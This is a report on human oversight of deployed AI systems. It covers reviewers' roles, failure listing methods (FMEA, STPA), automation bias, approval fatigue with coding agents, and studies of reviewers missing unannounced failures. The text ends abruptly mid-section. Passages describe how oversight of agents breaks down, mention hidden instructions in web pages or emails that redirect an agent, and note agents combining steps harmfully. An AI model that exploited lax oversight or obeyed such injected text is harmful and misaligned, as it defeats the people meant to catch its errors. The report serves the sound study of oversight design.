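# Human oversight of deployed AI systems: planned-for failures and the failures that occur

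## What is human oversight of an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system is the deliberate work of people who monitor the system and step in to prevent or limit harm. Examples include a radiologist checking the bleeds that an AI tool has marked on a head scan, a driver watching a car steer itself, and a university tutor reading a chatbot's answers to students. In this report, a reviewer is anyone who checks an AI system's outputs or actions. Organisations appoint reviewers because AI systems still make mistakes after testing and because the law requires it for some high-risk uses. The practice is older than modern AI, and researchers have spent decades studying the people who supervise automated aircraft, power stations and factories.

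### Definition and aims

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor how the system operates and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. The oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. This working definition grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers.

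"Deliberate" means that somebody has assigned a person to the role and trained them for it, so a customer who happens to spot an error is not overseeing the system. Oversight succeeds only if it reduces harm, so having a person present is not enough. Several people may share the work, with one checking individual outputs, an expert handling borderline cases, and developers tracking the system's behaviour over months.

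Other sources use the term less consistently. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" only for measures that act before or during operation to prevent a failure, and "oversight" mostly for management and for finding and repairing failures afterwards. Under Gaube and colleagues' definition, both count as oversight, provided that people do the monitoring and intervening.

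Oversight can have three aims, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. If the head-scan tool crashes, the radiologist reads the scans herself, which she can do safely only if she knows that it has stopped and which scans it has left unread. The second is error detection, which is harder because the tool keeps running and its wrong answers look like its right ones. The radiologist has to notice a bleed on a scan the tool marked clear, and overrule it. The third is synergy, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone. The radiologist must overrule the tool when it is wrong and accept its answer when it is right. If she overrules it too readily, she adds errors of her own, and patients may end up worse off than if the tool had worked alone.

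### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when the system cannot act until that person approves or answers, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) likens the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. One car can involve both. If it changes lanes only after the driver confirms, the driver is in the loop for lane changes. If it also reroutes around a traffic jam unless the driver objects, the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking is over before anyone could intervene, so a person can at most adjust the settings beforehand.

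Baum and Laux dispute that the gate is safer just because nothing happens without a human decision. They don't count it as oversight when somebody clicks "approve" on every item without judging it, because that person prevents nothing, even though their click is required. Manheim and Homewood similarly criticize a "veneer" of oversight, in which people's job is to approve what the computer has already decided. A person on the loop who watches attentively does provide oversight, even if she lets a hundred sound decisions through, because she would have stopped a bad one.

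An approver who examines each request and is free to refuse it still oversees the system, as well as helping to run it. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, but they see a tension between them, because someone who has to keep a process moving loses some of the detachment needed to judge it.

The dispute matters in practice for AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Many agents stop along the way to get the user's permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve one routine request after another until they no longer pay close attention to what they are approving, a decline known as approval fatigue.

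Oversight also varies in when the reviewer looks and how many outputs they examine. In real-time review, the reviewer checks single outputs while there is still time to stop the harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In review of aggregate behaviour, someone examines many outputs together, over days or weeks, as when a hospital's safety officer sees that the tool's error rate has gradually risen since the spring. Some failures are visible only in the aggregate. For example, a tool that serves one group of patients worse than another may produce nothing odd in any single case. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which uses "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review overall performance, notes that individual harm is discovered late in this arrangement.

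Reviewers can also read individual cases afterwards. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of eight tutors on a university statistics course over a three-month lecture period. Alongside their teaching, they read anonymised conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and gave feedback on at least five a week. Students had already read any bad explanation by the time a tutor found it, so the feedback could only improve later answers, and the tutors remained unsure whether it did.

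### Expected and unexpected failures

A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong. Missing a small bleed is one failure mode of the head-scan tool, and marking a harmless shadow as a bleed is another. An expected failure is one that the oversight's designers meant it to catch, so the screen shows signs of it, the instructions mention it, and the training covers it. An unexpected failure is one they did not plan for, or one that appears in a form nobody prepared the reviewer for.

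Whether a failure is expected depends on whether the oversight accounts for it. If the tool's developers know about a failure mode but the radiologist's screen and training leave it out, the failure is still unexpected for the radiologist. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses the term "unknown knowns" for a related case, in which AI safety testers overlook risks that people in other fields have documented.

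Surprises come in three kinds. The first is a failure that nobody listed. For example, after a software update, the head-scan tool might file accurate findings under the wrong patient's name, and nobody had thought to check the names. Safety researchers in other industries have long worried about such events. Hollnagel (2008) reproduces a scale by the sociologist Ron Westrum that starts with regular threats, which recur so often that an organisation learns a response. Next come irregular threats, such as the Apollo 13 accident, which people can imagine but which are too many and too varied for a standard response. The scale ends with unexampled events, which are virtually impossible to imagine.

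A failure can also be on the list but occur in an unfamiliar form. Everyone in the department may know that the tool misses small bleeds, but after a new scanner is installed, the tool may begin to miss large ones, or miss small ones ten times as often. Paries and Somvang (2017), in *Human capability to cope with unexpected events*, a study for Sweden's nuclear safety regulator after the Fukushima accident, treat the unexpected as a mismatch between what people perceive and what they expected, one they cannot immediately understand or manage. They point out that people who have thought of an event can still be surprised by how often it happens, how large it is or what causes it. A long list of failure modes therefore protects less than its length suggests, because each entry tends to describe one imagined version of a failure.

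The remaining kind is a failure of the oversight arrangement itself. Suppose the hospital has software that raises a flag whenever the radiologist and the tool disagree, and a fault stops the flags. The hospital would see no flags, just as it would if the radiologist and the tool had agreed on every case. Manheim and Homewood list more ordinary examples: staff who have become desensitised to alerts, harm that happens faster than a person can react, and organisations where employees gain nothing by raising an alarm. These failures are especially damaging because they let expected failures through as well.

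### The four steps of a catch

To catch any failure, a reviewer must be able to see signs of it, notice them, understand what they mean, and act in time to prevent or limit the harm. Gaube and colleagues give nearly the same preconditions but split the last into two: the reviewer must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a useful intervention must be available at that moment.

If any step fails, the error goes uncorrected. A radiologist who sees only the tool's verdict, not the scan, cannot notice the bleed. If she can see the scan, she may look at the wrong region or mistake the patch for a flaw in the image. If she recognises the bleed but has no authority to change the report and cannot reach anyone who does, the patient is no better off.

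The chance of a catch is the product of four conditional chances:

P(catch) = P(visible) × P(noticed, if visible) × P(understood, if noticed) × P(acted on in time, if understood)

Each figure is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, so the formula holds even when the steps influence one another. Manheim and Homewood suggest a coarser product of the same type, coverage × detection × remediation, for organisations with no better measure of their oversight.

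The numbers below are invented. They describe no real system and serve only to show how the arithmetic behaves.

| Step | Expected failure | Unexpected failure |
|---|---|---|
| Visible to the reviewer | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Noticed, if visible | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Understood, if noticed | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Acted on in time, if understood | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| **Chance of a catch** | **about 77%** | **about 5%** |

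Oversight fails in almost a quarter of cases even when the failures are expected and each of the four steps succeeds at least nine times in ten. For unexpected failures, no single success rate in the column is extremely low, but the product of the four rates is close to zero.

Now suppose that 30% of harmful failures are unexpected. Out of 1,000 harmful failures, the reviewer catches about 540 of the 700 expected ones and about 16 of the 300 unexpected ones, or about 56% overall. She misses about 444, of which about 284, nearly two thirds, are unexpected. An organisation with these figures would suffer most of its harm from failures its oversight was not built for, although such failures are the minority.

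Improving one step has a limited effect. If the reviewer noticed every visible sign of an unexpected failure, her chance of catching it would rise from 5% to 18%, because half of those failures would still be invisible to her and she would misread or mishandle many of the rest. Perfecting all four steps only for expected failures would raise the overall catch rate to about 72% at most.

The kinds of surprise probably affect different steps. If nobody listed a failure, nobody built a display for it or told the reviewer where to look, so it tends to stay invisible or unnoticed. If a familiar failure takes a strange form, the reviewer may see it but misread it. A fault in the oversight arrangement can lower any figure in either column.

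### Automation bias and the unpractised operator

A machine's answer can make its errors harder to notice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, cites a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that separates two errors. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice. Omission errors matter most for unexpected failures, because an aid may not flag a problem its builders never considered.

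The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. So a reviewer is likely to lean towards accepting suggestions if accepting takes one click and correcting takes ten. The size of this bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

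Monitoring also erodes the reviewer's skill, though more slowly. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the account that writers on AI oversight still start from. It describes operators of industrial plants whose job had shrunk to watching automatic controls and taking over when something went wrong. Skills decay without use, so an operator who once ran the plant well by hand becomes inexperienced after long enough as a monitor. But operators usually have to take over when something is wrong with the plant, which calls for unusual actions and more skill than average. The operator also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it, but a monitor who must step in at once doesn't have that time.

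Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An automatic alarm can take over the watching, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

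Bainbridge reasoned from research on plant operators and pilots, long before present AI systems, but some newer evidence supports the argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. This is a single result, and the report treats research on such effects as being at an early stage. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents in a position paper that relies partly on developers' own accounts of working with coding agents. They add that some users may never acquire the skills at all. Bainbridge anticipated this in 1983, observing that automated plants relied on the experience of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next operators would lack that experience. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated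 systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training the people who will.

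## Why is oversight designed for failures other than the ones that occur?

Designers usually begin with a list of ways the system could fail, then use it to write the reviewer's instructions and build her alerts. Oversight is therefore not designed for failures missing from the list, and several features of AI systems make such lists hard to complete.

### How engineers list failures

A standard method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The aerospace and car industries have long used it, and hospitals took it up in the 1990s. *MIL-STD-1629A*, a US military standard from 1980 that the Pentagon later cancelled, sets out eight steps:

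1. Define the system, including what each part should do and what counts as a failure.
2. Draw diagrams of how the parts depend on one another.
3. List the ways each part and connection could fail, and trace the effects on the part, the system and the mission.
4. Grade each failure mode by its worst potential consequence, from minor (an unscheduled repair) to catastrophic (a death or the loss of an aircraft).
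5. Record how an operator would detect the failure and what could compensate for it.
6. Choose design changes or other actions that remove the failure or control the risk.
7. Work out what else those changes would affect.
8. Write up the analysis, including the problems that design could not correct.

The standard gives prompts for the third step: a part might operate too early, fail to start on time, work intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output, or produce degraded output.

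Alerts and reviewer instructions come mainly from the fifth step. The analyst fills in a worksheet with one row per failure mode. One column lists the warning device or other sign that would reveal the failure to an operator, and "none" is an acceptable entry. Another gives the action the operator should take. An invented row for the head-scan tool follows.

| Worksheet column | Entry | What the radiologist gets |
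|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Tool marks a scan with a small bleed as clear | A warning in her training |
| Worst effect | Patient dies untreated | High priority for this row |
| Means of detection | No alert, but the bleed shows on the scan | The scan itself, beside the tool's verdict |
| Operator action | Read all "clear" scans of patients with head injuries | A written instruction to do so |

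A failure mode without a row in the table produces none of this. Even one with a row may get little attention, because many organisations rank the rows and deal with the top ones first. They score severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the three scores. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) object in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that such scores only put things in order, so their product has no clear meaning. For example, scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do 8, 3 and 8, but raising severity by one point increases the first product to 256 and the second only to 216.

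The method also has gaps by design. *MIL-STD-1629A* calls for all "predictable" failure modes, and analysts generally treat each failure as the only one in the system. They consider a second failure mainly when the first would go undetected. NASA notes in its software guidance that FMEA needs a fairly detailed design. The neural network inside a head-scan tool provides little such detail because its millions of numerical weights have no separate, labelled functions. An analyst may therefore be able to write "misses a bleed" but not which bleeds, or when.

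Two British hospital studies compared lists of possible failures with the incidents that staff reported. Shebl and colleagues had two teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, then searched three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of types that neither team had listed. Seven of the nine were omitted doses, the most frequently reported failure. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) made the same comparison for lung radiotherapy. The team listed 36 failure modes, which did not cover 13 of the 38 incidents reported over two years. Most of the 13 were delays or scheduling problems, but one was a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

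The samples are small, most of the incidents were minor, and staff do not report everything. Still, more than a third of the incidents in each study were missing from a list that experienced people had drawn up for a procedure they knew well. Even an ordinary failure, such as an omitted dose, can be unexpected simply because nobody in the meeting mentioned it.

### Starting from unsafe actions instead

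*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which starts from the observation that accidents can happen when every part works as intended. In one example, a car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. On Washington state ferries, the ship's motion set off the devices, and the rental cars blocked the decks until tow trucks arrived. An analyst asking how the device might break could easily have missed this problem.

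STPA has four steps. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. Next they ask when each control action could be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, taken when it would cause harm, badly timed, stopped too soon, or continued for too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could come about.

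Suppose the head-scan tool also moves urgent scans to the front of the radiologist's queue. That action is unsafe if the tool leaves a bleed at the back, promotes harmless scans ahead of urgent ones, promotes a scan too late to help, or moves a promoted scan back down before anyone has read it. In the last step of STPA, the analysts might realise that the radiologist could still believe the queue is in order of urgency after the sorting has stopped. STPA treats her beliefs as part of the system, and Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to assume that operators will perform as expected.

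According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA has found every scenario that the older methods found in every comparison, plus many more, at lower cost. They advocate the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the evidence. STPA still relies on people's imagination, although its prompts make them more likely to think of a scenario such as a parked car on a moving ship.

### Past incidents and the failures they leave out

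Much of any list of failure modes comes from experience. *MIL-STD-1629A* tells analysts to look for them in test results, or in records of similar equipment when no tests exist. Gilmore and Rowbottom's facilitator drafted 34 failure modes partly from the hospital's old risk assessments, and the rest of the team then removed two and added four. Starting this way is sensible, but records are more likely to include failures that somebody noticed.

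An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. A system has 100 failures, of which 80 are easy to catch and 20 are hard. Reviewers catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 72 and 2. Easy failures therefore make up 97% of their incident log, although a fifth of all failures were hard. Anyone who writes next year's instructions from the log will see only 2 of the 20 hard ones.

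Now suppose that developers fix every caught failure for good, no new failures appear, and all the unfixed ones recur. The same reviewers, working just as well as before, would get these results on average:

| Round | Easy failures | Hard failures | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 74 | 74% |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 9 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 16.2 | 2.3 | 14% |

The repairs reduced the number of missed failures from 26 to 17 and then to about 15, but the catch rate also fell because most of the easily caught failures were gone. A manager might blame the reviewers after seeing only the falling rate, or would overestimate the protection they now give by relying only on the original 74%. In practice, the catch rate would fall less steeply because updates bring new failures of both kinds and repairs are imperfect.

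Tests before release have a similar bias, because developers fix what the tests reveal and ship what they don't.

### Use that differs from the tests

A test result describes how a system behaves under the conditions of the test. Manheim and Homewood argue that designers can set reliable limits in advance only for a system they know well and that gives them enough feedback. They consider such limits impossible to design if the context changes or nothing constrains what the system may do. A car's fuel injection system meets the requirements for setting limits in advance, but a chatbot that people use for homework, medical worries and legal letters does not.

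Deployed systems are often used for longer than their tests cover. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) points out that a system can pass tests of single questions and still fail over a long conversation. A user can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent, or a false statement can enter the system's memory and be treated as established fact weeks later. A reviewer who sees one message at a time would find nothing wrong. An update can also pass its tests and still fail in use. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had passed its tests but made the model excessively flattering.

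### Agents and open-ended systems

Testers can't list everything an AI agent might do because there are too many possible action sequences. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps can follow 10²⁰ different sequences. Testing them all at a million sequences a second would take about three million years. Most would be pointless or harmless, so testers pick the ones that look risky, which again limits them to failures they can imagine.

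An agent's actions may also be harmful only in combination. An agent might have good reason to read a confidential file and good reason to send an email, yet cause harm by doing one after the other. A reviewer who judges each step separately could approve both. Kasneci and Kasneci add that a slight misreading of an instruction, which would produce a wrong sentence in a chatbot, can lead an agent with tools to alter data or change permissions. Outsiders can also influence the sequence of actions by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads.

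*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) examines a further difficulty, raised by general-purpose systems, in the context of policing. A narrow tool does one defined job, such as judging whether two photographs show the same face. Its developers can measure its error rate, and findings from one police force are useful to another. The officer who reviews a match does not need to repeat the comparison, only to check whether the result fits what else she knows, for instance that the suspect was abroad that day.

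When a general-purpose model summarises a case file, it does the analysis that the officer would otherwise have done. To find an error in the summary, Relins and Birks argue, she must already know the right analysis or work it out herself. The summary therefore saves her little work unless she skips a real check. Her employer can't give her a good list of what to look for either, because researchers know that such models invent facts and show bias, but not what form these failures will take in a particular force's safeguarding referrals.

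The argument is strongest for omissions. An officer can check a stated date against the file in seconds, so some verification is much faster than redoing the work. But she has to read the file to discover that the summary leaves out a witness. Relins and Birks offer reasoning rather than an experiment with reviewers, and the effort of checking surely varies from task to task.

### Untested assumptions about people

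Even a complete list of machine failures would omit failures by the people overseeing the machine. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort failures of supervised systems into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws or workplace demands. They argue that which failures are likely depends on what the person can do.

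In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the system continue or stop it, like a driver who must accept or reject a single suggested route. The main risks are tiredness, automation bias and reluctance to press the stop button. In "endpoint action", the system does its work and leaves one decision to the person, like a driver choosing among several routes. Much depends on whether the options are complete and comprehensible, and on how much time the person has. In "involved interaction", the person and the system exchange questions and answers throughout. Chiodo and colleagues prefer this where possible because it gives the person the most influence. However, roles can blur, and many small exchanges can give a false impression of scrutiny. Chiodo and colleagues built the categories from consultations with start-ups and from earlier literature, and have not measured how often each failure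 occurs.

They apply the scheme to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but it had not been programmed to recognise people crossing the road outside a marked crossing, and it misclassified her for about four seconds. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down for almost six seconds, after 19 minutes in which she had not needed to do anything. The arrangement relied on a person staying ready to act through long idle periods, and Bainbridge had given reasons in 1983 to doubt that people can do this.

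The Boeing 737 MAX, which involved no AI, shows what can happen when designers list the right failure but misjudge the response. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. A false reading from one sensor was enough to trigger the software. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

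*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that Boeing had considered unintended activation of MCAS when it assessed the risk. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act at once to relieve the forces on the control column and would follow the procedure they had memorised. On that basis Boeing rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and the rating determined how strict the safety requirements were.

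Boeing had put pilots in a simulator to check the rating, but the engineers simulated only the movement of the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS adjusts, and not the false sensor reading that triggered it. The pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn. In the real failure, the false reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline crews therefore faced what looked like several problems, each with its own checklist, instead of the single problem tested in the simulator.

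Three crews faced the failure in flight, and each responded differently. On the Lion Air flight before the fatal one, the crew switched off the electric trim, switched it on again, saw the problem return and left the trim off for the rest of the flight. They worked through three checklists and landed safely. The next crew in the same aircraft countered more than 20 automatic nose-down movements over six minutes, but did not fully counter the last ones. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

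The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. US aviation guidance had allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts. Among its seven recommendations, the board asked regulators to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, to develop validated ways of testing assumptions about pilots, and to require displays that show crews which action comes first. The NTSB stressed that it was not analysing the accident pilots' actions. Three flights cannot show how most crews would have responded, but they do show that trained professionals may not recognise an expected failure when it comes with symptoms that nobody included in the test.

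An AI developer that lowers a risk rating because "a human will review the output" is similarly assuming that the reviewer will notice the failure. To test that assumption, the developer would have to show reviewers the failure under their usual working conditions, including time pressure and other alerts.

### Defences that need no list

Designers can't fairly be faulted for leaving out a failure that nobody has imagined, and the law similarly limits some duties to what is "reasonably foreseeable". But this doesn't excuse the hospital teams' omitted doses or Boeing's missing alerts, which people could have found in an incident database or by simulating the faulty sensor.

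Designers can limit the damage from an unforeseen failure without knowing its cause. An agent without permission to delete patient records cannot delete them, whether it has misread an instruction, followed a hidden one in an email or failed in a way nobody has seen before. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that a mechanism outside the model authorise its actions. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need confirmation from a person shown the evidence, and high-risk ones would need independent verification. Making actions reversible also limits the damage. If the head-scan tool files only draft reports and the hospital keeps every earlier version, staff can undo an unforeseen error once they find it.

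Open-ended reporting lets people describe a problem that fits no category on the form. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (2024) describes a pilot scheme in which radiotherapy staff reported incidents and near misses. A safety officer trained in FMEA examined reports of problems that seemed new, linked some to failure modes already in the database and considered adding the others to the risk assessment. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failure modes after reading their hospital's incident reports.

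Adding a second reviewer protects against fewer kinds of failure than it seems to. Manheim and Homewood observe that further review can make up for a reviewer's occasional lapses, but not if reviewers lack the understanding to recognise a type of failure. For example, two radiologists with the same training, using the same screen, are likely to miss the same kinds of failure.

The general defences also have limits. Somebody still has to decide which actions are high-risk, although a list of harmful actions is usually shorter than a list of everything that might cause them. Tight permissions also make an agent less useful. Permitted actions can still cause harm that cannot be undone, as when a patient follows bad advice from a chatbot that is only allowed to write text. For policing, Relins and Birks would go further and pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have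 studied how they behave in specific police tasks. Reporting works only if somebody notices that something is wrong, often without having been told what to look for.

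## Do reviewers notice failures they were not told to look for?

Most people miss failures they were not told to look for, judging by experiments in which researchers slipped one into someone's work unannounced. The reason is less clear. A reviewer may miss a failure because she did not expect it, because such failures are so rare that she has stopped looking, or because the work is so dull that her mind has wandered. A warning would make her expect the failure, but the failure would still be rare and the work still dull.

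### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for the user's permission before it runs a command on their computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of how well people refuse dangerous commands at these prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but nobody told them which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

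The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points). They blocked about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not depend on session length.

Approval fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for instance by clicking faster from the start. Fatigue within the session can't explain why about 83% of the early commands got through. Some testers may have already had a habit of clicking past such prompts, and others may have read the command without recognising the danger. The vendor recorded only approvals and refusals, which don't show whether testers failed to notice the command or failed to understand it.

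These testers would have added little as a second check after the automated one, which caught 937 commands and missed 116. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 it missed (about 5%), compared with about 15% of those it caught, which suggests that some commands were hard for both.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results in the post announcing that the automated check would become the default. The comparison favours the check because Anthropic built it to block harmful actions, whereas the testers had signed up for a coding study. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check or the testers blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers were probably less careful because they had no project of their own to lose, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful.

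Anthropic also has data from people doing their own work, who approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. The two rates measure different things, since a plan is easier to judge than a line of code and a user may reject one because she prefers a different approach. Still, they suggest that users are willing to disagree with the agent when it shows them something they have an opinion about.

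Reading an agent's plan closely may not help reviewers catch dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. That kind of review would miss a dangerous command that was never in the plan.

Many users have gone further and turned off at least some permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts entirely. Approval fatigue can therefore lead users to stop reviewing actions altogether, as well as to review them less carefully.

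### When attention is on something else

Psychologists have for decades studied a similar problem called inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because they are focused on something else. In the best-known demonstration, by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, viewers counted the passes in a basketball game, and many did not see a person in a gorilla costume walk through the scene.

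In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe tested whether radiologists notice things they were not told to look for. They asked radiologists and novices to search stacks of CT images for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into a few of the slides. Only 4 of the 24 radiologists and none of the novices noticed it, according to *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023). With so few radiologists, the true rate of noticing could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 37%, but even 37% is low for people who examine images for a living.

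Radiologists probably notice more of the unplanned findings that matter than the gorilla result suggests, because a gorilla is not a medical finding. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists train to detect incidental findings, which are significant findings other than the main object of the search, and may have specific strategies for finding them. One example is a lung nodule on a scan taken to check for pneumonia. But an AI tool can fail in ways that are more like the gorilla than the nodule. Nothing in a radiologist's search strategy for bleeds would lead her to check whether the tool had filed its findings under the right patient's name.

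Reviewers also have to divide their attention between tasks. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) asked 24 adults to keep a target centred with a joystick and balance fuel between tanks in a simple flight simulation, while a computer monitored four gauges for faults. The gauges showed 16 faults every ten minutes. The computer corrected the faults it detected, and the participant had ten seconds to catch each one it missed. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed.

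For half the participants, the computer consistently caught either 14 or 9 of every 16 faults. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The variable group was soon catching more than 80% of the faults the computer missed, while the constant group caught a much smaller share. Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the computer missed two or seven of the 16 faults. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up with the variable group.

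Participants became complacent about a failure they had been warned of and had seen many times, apparently because the computer behaved the same way throughout. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, added a condition in which watching the gauges was the only task. In two experiments with 40 people, the gap between constant and changing reliability appeared after about 20 minutes when people had other tasks as well, but those who only watched the gauges detected failures very efficiently under either kind of reliability. People could spot the faults, so the problem was how they divided their attention. Someone who approves an agent's commands while working on something else is in the same position as the participants with several tasks, for whom detecting failures was harder.

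### Rare failures

People also miss failures they are looking for when those failures are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that observers searching images miss far more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport security staff are susceptible to it too, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare. It also reports that much of the research on remedies has found the effect hard to reduce.

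In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game. The players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which were ultra-rare, each appearing in fewer than 0.15% of searches. They spotted the ultra-rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff's explanation is that searchers track how often each item turns up and give low priority to those that almost never do.

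A reviewer can therefore be told to look for a failure mode and still pay it little attention. That failure mode may also be much rarer than failures in general. In mammography, Mitroff's example, about one examination in 100 or 200 shows cancer, but a particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. Likewise, an AI tool might err in one case out of 100 but make a specific dangerous error in one out of 5,000.

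Researchers disagree about how much rarity itself causes people to miss targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that in many of the resulting misses they had noticed the target but answered too quickly. They could catch these mistakes when allowed to correct their last response. An "undo" button might recover such misses, but it would not help a reviewer who never noticed the problem.

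In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to tedium. They measured how often 60 people's minds wandered during searches in which a target appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. If they are right, shorter shifts and more varied work could prevent many misses even if failures stayed just as rare. Their rare targets were far more common than the ultra-rare items in the baggage game, so the explanation may not apply to failures that a reviewer sees once a year.

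### Finding the error in an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies at Microsoft Research of people reviewing a computer-use agent, which operates a web browser much as a person would. The agent leaves a trace of its plan, actions and explanations, along with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Errors were common, and participants had a reason to look for them.

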